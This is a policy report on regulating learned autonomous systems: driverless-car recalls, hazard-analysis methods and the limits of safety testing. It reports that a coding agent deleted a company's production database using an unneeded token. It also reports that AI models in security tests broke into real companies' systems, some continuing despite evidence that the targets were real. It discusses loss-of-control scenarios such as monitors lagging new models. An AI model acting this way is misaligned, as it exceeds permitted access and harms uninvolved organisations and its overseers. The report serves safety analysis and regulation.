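# Which safety practices to require of autonomous systems, and the research needed to find their new dangers

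## Learned autonomous systems and why they are hard to regulate

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Software agents, a newer example, are AI models that pursue a goal by using tools, accounts and other programs. Businesses use them to write code, fill in web forms and update customer records. Most autonomous systems now depend on machine learning, meaning engineers train important parts of the software on data instead of writing rules for them. Safety regulation developed mostly for machines whose makers could state beforehand what each part should do.

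Regulators have to adapt their rules while the systems are already in service. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week across four US states. Its average safety record looks good. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites two independent analyses that support the broader claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

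A good average safety record is little help in predicting particular failures. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began to investigate Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the trigger. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 such incidents, and NHTSA thought others were very likely, given the fleet's mileage. Waymo recalled the software that December. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that eleven months later NHTSA was asking whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. In the same month California barred the cars from its freeways. The Straits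 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* attributes the ban to a series of incidents in active construction zones.

California had rewritten its driverless-car rules only that April. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. A regulator who holds back at such a time is also making a choice, because the companies' own practices then take the place of regulation.

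Much less public evidence is available for software agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries it tried to fill. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The index covers only what companies published or chose to tell its compilers, so someone may have run a test even where the entry is blank. A regulator without the power to demand test results has no better access to them than the compilers had.

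### The basic terms

Autonomy is a matter of degree, so any rule needs a threshold. A taxi that changes lanes with nobody at the wheel is clearly autonomous, and so is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands while its user does something else. Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it met four conditions: it works with little oversight, it breaks a broad goal into steps and makes at least three tool calls on its own, it can change things on a computer, and it handles vague instructions across related tasks. The third condition excludes chatbots that only converse.

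A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In a driverless car, it might be the network that detects pedestrians in camera images. In a software agent, it is the language model that selects the next command, though ordinary code around the model may still check permissions or log what happens. Legal definitions often fail to make this distinction. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system could include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, which depends on whether a model produces its output "without being completely defined by human knowledge". That definition still covers some older expert systems that were never trained, but it excludes programs that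 only follow fixed rules.

A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) its makers designed it for. Waymo's approved domain in California includes all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Few software agents have such an explicitly defined domain. PocketOS, a small American maker of software for car rental firms, had given its coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live service. The staging environment was the intended operating domain, but no technical restriction kept the agent within it.

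A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm is. Standing water on a fast road is a hazard for a driverless car. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software might slow for such water and then drive into it. The recall came after an empty car came upon a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The risk depends on how often cars encounter flooded roads, how fast they are going, and who is inside.

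At PocketOS, the hazard was an access token, a digital key that could be used to delete live data. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the agent encountered a mismatched credential, found the token and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data and made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. A token with too much authority is still a hazard after that change, but the likely harm is smaller.

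### What learning changes

In conventional safety engineering, someone writes a specification of what a part must do, programmers build the part, and testers check it against the specification. To make a learned system, engineers instead choose the data, the structure of a network and a numerical score for good output, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well. Nobody writes a full specification of what the system must do, so an inspector has none to check its behaviour against.

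Writing a specification for a learned system after it has been trained is hard. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, for example, tells a driver who has started overtaking to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Drivers learn what that means from an instructor, over many cases, and no one has reduced it to distances and speeds that hold on every road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of writing specifications as a bottleneck for every method of assurance, since formal proof needs a property to prove, testing needs a criterion for passing, and a monitor needs a condition to watch for. Perception is even harder to specify because, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), existing specification languages do not capture what it would mean for a computer vision system to be correct.

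Learned systems have training data instead of a specification, and their performance depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble that data. Learned models are also highly nonlinear, so a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A conventional program may behave badly in conditions its designers did not foresee, but a programmer can usually find the code responsible. A learned component in unfamiliar conditions still returns an answer as usual, often with no sign that the conditions differ from those in its training data.

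Regulators and companies define an operating domain by roads and weather, but the limits of a system's training data do not follow those boundaries, so a system can meet situations inside its domain that its data did not cover. Freeways were inside Waymo's approved domain when, in April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones of a closed lane near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the behaviour to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company did not say whether its training data were at fault, and its permit would not have shown whether they were.

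Autonomous systems also differ from older machinery because a software update alters every copy that receives it, whereas a careless driver endangers the people near one car and a bad weld may affect one production batch. The school bus recall is the clearest case on record. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and these had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

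The first known event came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the mechanism in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such passes, and the company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. No collisions resulted. Any large program can have a conflict between two features, and Waymo's report does not state whether the new prediction method was learned. Learning makes such conflicts harder to catch beforehand, because an engineer cannot tell from a changed set of parameters which behaviours will change.

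Repairs spread the same way. The construction-zone repair reached every driverless-capable Waymo vehicle between 16 and 29 June 2026, far faster than garages could replace a part. Fast delivery is not evidence that a repair works, as NHTSA's November query about the school buses shows. Software agents often share an underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a change by one supplier can alter many other companies' products without their involvement.

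It is also hard to find out why a system took a particular action. Investigators can usually establish the inputs and outputs, but a large model may have trillions of interacting parameters, and its intermediate calculations do not correspond to steps that a person could follow. A language model will explain its actions on request, but the explanation can mislead investigators. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain itself and received what he called a confession, a fluent list of the safety rules it had broken. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such an explanation need not be true. The command log and the token's permissions are better evidence of what went wrong.

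Some of the difficulty would exist even without learning. Nolte and colleagues, engineers from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, argue that standards writers separate "AI" problems from ordinary ones too sharply. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world, meaning surroundings that no designer can list in full, and a car running entirely on hand-written rules would face it too. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles. If nobody has specified that parked vehicles can hide people, the design is unsafe before anyone has decided how to build it. If the builders then choose a learned component, the same omission leaves the training set without labelled hidden areas.

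The distinction comes from a position paper with a hypothetical case, but it is useful to a regulator, and the recalls fit it reasonably well. Black-box models, fragile responses to small changes in input, and doubts about whether the data cover enough are problems of learning, and require rules about learned components. Regulators should address unforeseen situations with a carefully defined operating domain and monitoring in the field, whether or not the software is learned.

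### Knowledge, control and the supply chain

Most safety regulation assumes that the regulated firm can foresee the risks of its activity, control them, and explain any failure afterwards. Reed and colleagues examine this assumption in four regimes (UK financial services, data protection, online platform regulation and the EU AI Act) and conclude that autonomy weakens every part of it. The user of an agent sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, revises them as it goes, and may call on other agents that the firm has never assessed. A firm that does not know what an agent will do cannot list the risky actions in advance, so it has trouble designing safeguards and deciding what to correct after something goes wrong.

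What is known about a system's risks is spread across its supply chain. The developer that trains the model knows its general failings but not where it will be used. One or more deployers, often smaller firms, then adapt the model for a sector without fully knowing those failings. The business that uses the system understands its own purposes better than the others do but knows the least about the model. Commercial confidentiality keeps some of this knowledge from being passed down the chain. Some risks also arise only from the combination of the model, its adaptations and its use, so no company in the chain knew of them to report.

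PocketOS is a small example. Anthropic supplied the model, Anysphere the coding tool Cursor, Railway the storage, and PocketOS the task and the project rules. The loss depended on an unprompted decision to delete, a token with far more authority than the task needed, an interface that required no confirmation, and backups kept on the same storage volume as the originals. Crane says he did not know the backups were stored there, although Railway's documentation mentioned it. He is an injured party, but even on a less sympathetic reading of his account, no one company was aware of all four facts.

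Reed and colleagues leave out driverless cars, which they consider a separate case because the cars are tested and certified before use. Yet Waymo develops the driving software, owns every affected car and collects the data from all of them, so knowledge and control are about as concentrated in one company as they can be, and it still did not foresee the school bus conflict. This suggests that repairing the supply chain for agents would help a great deal but would not solve the problem of foreseeing dangers.

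One possible answer is to hold the firm responsible for the result, whether or not it could have foreseen it. Data protection authorities have largely done so. The Dutch regulator, for example, rejected the tax authority's defence that a poorly understood model, and no human being, had discriminated against benefit claimants. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach settles who is responsible, but they doubt that the duty stays absolute in practice. Regulators issue guidance and treat firms that follow it more leniently, which lowers the standard towards due diligence. Penalties can also discourage monitoring, since a firm that monitors its system closely produces evidence against itself. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the system's user chiefly responsible, while also regulating suppliers and requiring everyone in the supply chain to share much more information. Microsoft, itself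 a large supplier, funded the work, though a proposal to regulate suppliers does not appear to favour them.

### Two questions and an order of work

A regulator in this position has to answer two easily confused questions: which practices to require now, and what still needs to be found out. For example, a regulator could immediately require a company to test every new release against encounters with school buses before sending it to the fleet. Whether such a test would have exposed the conflict in the August 2025 release is a factual question that depends on how closely the simulated buses, and the predictions about them, matched those on the road. People disagree about how far a regulator may go in requiring practices while such factual questions remain open, but regulators should at least know which of the two questions they are answering when they write a rule.

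Deciding which practices to require begins with a list of dangers, drawn from engineers' analysis and incident records, followed by an assessment of how much testing can establish about each. A regulator needs both to judge whether to act on the available evidence, and to choose between requiring a specific step, setting a result to reach, obliging companies to manage their own risks, and demanding information. The regulator then considers individual practices: safety management and outside review, controls on training data and later changes, operating limits and the power to stop the system, human supervision, and incident reporting. Research comes last because the earlier steps determine which questions are worth funding, and its results may lead the regulator to amend existing rules.

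## How to list the dangers, and what the lists have missed

A regulator can learn of a danger from an incident, or from engineers who study a design before anyone uses it. Engineers call this kind of study hazard analysis and have several standard procedures for it. Many of these procedures come from industries where accidents usually began with a broken part, but in most of the driverless-car incidents described below, no part had broken.

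### Analysis that starts from a broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, writes down each way it could fail, and traces what that failure would do to the whole machine. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice, and the team deals with the highest-scoring failures first. For a driverless car, the list would include a stuck brake actuator and a loss of power to the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

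Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident, such as a car that cannot brake. The analyst sets out the combinations of failures that would cause it, marking where one failure is enough and where several must coincide. Suppose the main brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and the backup fails to take over once in 1,000 times the car needs it. The car then loses its brakes about once in 10 million hours. This figure holds only if the two failures are independent. They are not independent if the backup runs the same trained network as the main system, because both copies will misread the same image.

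In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process step by step, applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to what each step should do, and discusses the consequences.

These methods still suit brakes, wiring and power supplies, but they are weaker where software makes the decisions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considered all three for use on AI developers and set them aside. FMEA and fault trees trace an accident to parts that failed, so an analyst can miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. HAZOP needs a clear intention for every step, and a learned component has no full specification to supply one. The paper also rejected numerical risk estimates for loss of control over AI, because there is no agreed breakdown of the steps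 that lead to it and no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to calculate a frequency.

### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, gives commands to some process and receives feedback about it. An accident can happen because a command was wrong for the circumstances, even though every part did what its designers intended. The analyst takes four steps:

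1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would rule those hazards out.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which controller commands each process and what feedback it gets.
3. Go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or continue it too long.
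4. Work out why each of those unsafe commands might occur, for instance because feedback arrives late or the controller has a wrong picture of its surroundings.

For a driverless car approaching standing water, the losses are death or injury and the destruction of the car. The hazard is a car in water deep enough to stall it or carry it away. One constraint is that the car must not enter water it cannot cross. A second-level constraint is that if it does enter such water, the system must detect this and get the passengers to safety.

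The control structure has at least three controllers. The driving software commands the brakes and steering, with feedback from cameras and other sensors. A remote worker can reverse a stranded car. Operations staff decide which roads are open to the fleet, partly on the basis of weather alerts. For two of the commands, the third step produces entries like these:

| How the command goes wrong | The driving software brakes to a stop | Operations staff close a road to the fleet |
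|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The car slows but drives into water it cannot cross | A burst water main floods a road with no weather alert, and the road stays open |
| Given when it does harm | The car stops in a fast lane for a shallow puddle, and the car behind hits it | Staff end service at once, and passengers have to get out in the storm |
| Too late | The car brakes when its front wheels are already in the water | The flood comes before the official warning |
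| Ended too soon | The car stops, then moves off while the water is still rising | Staff reopen the road when the rain ends, while an underpass is still full |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. The software might not send the brake command because the car's sensors cannot measure the water's depth. Its designers may have allowed it to continue slowly through water it classed as only possibly impassable. It might also rate stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than the water, in which case a place to pull over would help more than a better sensor. An FMEA of the same car could miss all of these causes because none involves a failed part.

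STPA does not supply the knowledge that goes into the table, so someone still has to think of the burst water main. Analysts must also use a good deal of judgement to decide where the system ends and what counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would produce different lists.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, also covers dangers that arise without a fault. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics. In ISO 21448, a "functional insufficiency" is a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. It becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition, such as low sun or a reflection on a wet road.

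The standard sorts the scenarios a car could meet by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them. If a scenario is known and safe, engineers only have to confirm that the car behaves safely. If it is known and unsafe, they change the design or narrow the operating domain, then test the result. Engineers can't write tests for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they search for them by driving long distances, varying the conditions in simulation and watching the cars in service. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known unsafe scenario. Scenarios that are unknown and safe do no harm. The work continues until the company can argue that the remaining risk from unsafe scenarios, known and unknown, is acceptable.

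This division is most useful to a regulator as a check on a company's effort. A company that shows only test results for known scenarios has not shown how it looks for unknown ones. The division does not provide an estimate of how many unsafe scenarios are still unknown, which is a separate research problem. It also does not specify whose knowledge counts. Well before any manufacturer lists the scenario, a fire department may know that driverless cars block its engines.

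### What the methods found at AI developers

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical company that uses its own AI agents to write code. They studied loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no operational data from any developer, so they constructed this generic company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what agents could run.

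They analyzed the documents themselves with system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which checks whether a written plan gives every control an owner and enough feedback. They found about 50 points where the published plans were incomplete or inconsistent. The plans named nobody responsible for maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing or restricting a model. They named someone with authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it.

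The STPA produced eight hazards, one of which was that safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do. In one scenario, the oversight team shuts an agent down after it has done damage. This could happen even with every component working, either because the team recognised the problem in time but waited for approval, or because the alert sat in a queue.

The remaining method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is used to study how small, ordinary variations add up. Applying it suggested that permissions, monitoring and review could all loosen together over months, because each exception looks reasonable and the same pressure for speed acts on all three. A new model could arrive overnight while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code could confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. And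 as agents write more of the tests and documentation, their earlier work could become the standard for judging their later work.

Nobody has yet confirmed any of these possibilities at a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually do their work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go, so a duty with no published owner may well have one inside the company. The researchers did not rank their findings by severity or likelihood because the public record could not support it. They also used a language model to propose many of the candidate scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is a poor guide to an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

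Still, the exercise took little effort and required no special access. A regulator could ask a company about each gap, and the answers would show which gaps are real.

### Five dangers of learning and autonomy

These search methods work better when the analyst has some idea of what to look for. Five dangers belong in any analysis of a system that learns and acts on its own.

An autonomous system may encounter conditions unlike those in its training data. This danger is the hardest for outsiders to confirm, because companies rarely publish what their data contain. A regulator can ask a company to compare the conditions in the system's stated operating domain with its training examples, and to report which conditions have few or no examples.

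A system's goal may omit something people care about or give it too little weight. Engineers train or program the system to balance several considerations, and those they leave out have no influence on the result. The construction-zone recall that Waymo reported to NHTSA is a possible example, since the software may have given other freeway hazards too much weight. A plain-language instruction can have the same defect if it specifies a target but not what is off limits.

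Vehicles or agents that run the same software share its faults. According to the estimate filed with NHTSA, all 3,791 vehicles in the flooded-road recall had the defect, as did all those in the school bus recall. An analyst who considers one car at a time will underestimate this danger and miss the problems that appear only when many cars do the same thing at once. The remedy is to repeat the analysis with the whole fleet as the system.

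A system may also pursue its task past the limits its users had in mind. An agent that can't do its task the intended way may look for another, using access nobody meant it to use, as the PocketOS agent did when it found the token. More capable agents find more alternatives, so a limit that worked for one model may not work for the next.

The fifth danger is harmful interaction with people or with other systems. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May 2026 when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo later recalled the software, and The Straits Times reports that it completed the update on 6 November. In STPA terms, the car ended its stop too soon, because it should have waited until the officer released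 it, whether or not it could still see the officer.

The categories overlap, and most real incidents belong to more than one, so the list is more useful for helping an analyst think of dangers than for classifying incidents.

### Floods, a power cut and emergency scenes

The flooded-road recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026. As in the first entry of the table, the car's software had detected that the water might be impassable. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports that the flood swept the empty car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes the same day to restrict where its cars could go while engineers developed a permanent remedy. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

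An analysis could have foreseen this danger. Waymo's software already recognised flood water and responded to it, so somebody at the company had thought about floods. The recall report describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the software allowed it. The analysis would have needed to examine the car's full response on fast roads, from detecting the water to stopping safely, including where the car could safely wait.

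A month later, on 20 May, cars got stuck in Atlanta despite the new restrictions. A journalist's usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Her car got stuck three times, and a remote worker had to reverse it out of the water twice. Waymo said the flooding had come before any flash flood advisory. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as a burst water main. Waymo then paused service in six southern cities. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported another pause after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

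By May, flooding was a known danger. The interim remedy relied on operations staff to keep cars away from water, which works only if they know where the water will be. The recall also concerned higher-speed roads, so it may not have covered some of the later events. An STPA that included the staff as well as the software could have shown that the remedy depended on timely warnings, and the regulator could reasonably have asked for one in April.

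The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is a clearer case of a danger that appears only across a fleet. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, which is how the public learned of the problem. Waymo later explained that its cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

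Waymo's engineers had therefore planned for an unlit signal. The harder case was hundreds of unlit signals at once, which somebody should have considered because power cuts are common. Simple arithmetic would have been a good start. If 200 cars each request help once every ten minutes and each reply takes a minute, twenty workers would be busy without a break, and any further requests would have to wait while the cars blocked the road. To find this problem, an analyst needs to include the remote staff in the control structure, treat a late reply as an unsafe command, and ask what could make every car request help at once.

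NHTSA connected separate events to find that driverless cars were interfering with police and other first responders. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, the term ISO 21448 uses, and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

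The letter contains no counts or company names, so nobody can use it to work out how often the cars interfere or whether human drivers interfere less often. The agency has the stronger argument on foreseeability, because emergency scenes are a routine part of city traffic and any list of road situations drawn up with a fire department would include them. It is unclear from the letter whether developers missed these scenes or listed them and failed to solve them. A company that missed them needs to include firefighters and police officers in its analysis and show the officer at the scene as a controller whose commands the car must obey. If the company already knew of them, it has an engineering problem, and the regulator should ask why the cars were in service before the company had solved it.

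### Models that entered real systems during tests

The most surprising events of 2026 involved software agents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated target. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes the three incidents it found in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

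In August Anthropic came across a set of records that its search had missed, and found a fourth incident from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its 9 September assessment.

Other companies reported similar events. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both that case and Anthropic's to configuration errors. Meta said in a statement carried by Shepparton News that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May and had stopped when it determined they were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security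 test* (2026).

The incidents at all three companies involved the same outside tester, Irregular. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that some of its test environments had internet access by mistake. OpenAI also reported that, separately from the Hugging Face case, a misconfigured outside test had let its models reach the public internet. A mistake at one supplier thus affected competing developers.

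A test can harm a real company only if the connection to the internet is open and the model attacks something outside the exercise. A traditional fault tree would have found the first condition, because an open connection is an ordinary failed barrier. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits.

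Carlucci and colleagues could not have caught this in their study, published in June, because they drew the boundary of their system around the developer and excluded outside suppliers. Their general worry about late intervention does apply, because the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours each and Anthropic discovered them only afterward, in some cases months later.

The models' behaviour once they were outside is harder to judge, and the companies' accounts of it differ. Google does not regard its case as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure, saying that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it largely withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and given it clearer evidence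 that its surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to judge the system real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but kept going in most of the reruns. Anthropic's revised account is based on experiments, so it is more credible than the July account, which relied largely on the models' own stated reasons. The revised account is still Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and the company has engaged METR, an independent evaluation group,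 to investigate.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before, so the general danger was on its list. It says it had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. After adding such a test, it found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Those rates are hard to interpret because the newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

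Sealing the test environment would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 had again taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access.

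## How much safety testing can prove

A regulator cannot tell from a list of dangers how often each one will occur. Companies usually answer that question with a record of miles travelled or trial runs completed with few or no accidents. How much such a record can prove depends mostly on how rare the accident is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a fixed chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A regulator who wants 95% confidence needs the value of r at which a record with no fatal crashes would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound on r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a car has gone 3,000 miles without a fatal crash, the regulator can be 95% confident that it has fewer than one per 1,000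 miles, but can't claim a lower rate with the same confidence.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. It used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure quoted from the report in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The cars would have to drive that far without a death just to show that they are no worse than people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.34 in 2022, and at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The 2022 rate requires 224 million miles, and the full range requires about 214 to 273 million. If there is one death, whoever was at fault, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the distance at the 2022 rate rises to about 354 million miles.

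Showing an improvement over human drivers takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a fleet 20% safer would have about 44. Chance alone typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would show a gap that large only about half the time. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 11 billion miles, by the same approximation.

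Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that 100 test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replied that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those cars would be carrying the public for all 14 years. Kalra and Paddock were asking what test driving could show before release, so a larger fleet on public roads does not change their answer.

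Showing that a system is dangerous takes much less testing than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few thousand miles are enough to establish a rate that high. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A regulator can therefore reject a dangerous system after modest testing, even where no feasible test could prove a system safe.

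### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. But the company does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Waymo has enough data to assess more common outcomes. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The first figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small count, but its 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes still implies a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

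The latest peer-reviewed paper behind these figures, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes, and raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. The largest reduction, both in the paper and in the current figures, is in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has now had 15 such crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 404. It has had 88 rear-end collisions, about half the 169 expected of human drivers.

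The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison and has submitted it to a journal. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met or might have met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The expected figures below are the study's human rates multiplied by that distance.

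| Crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
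| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | too few to estimate |

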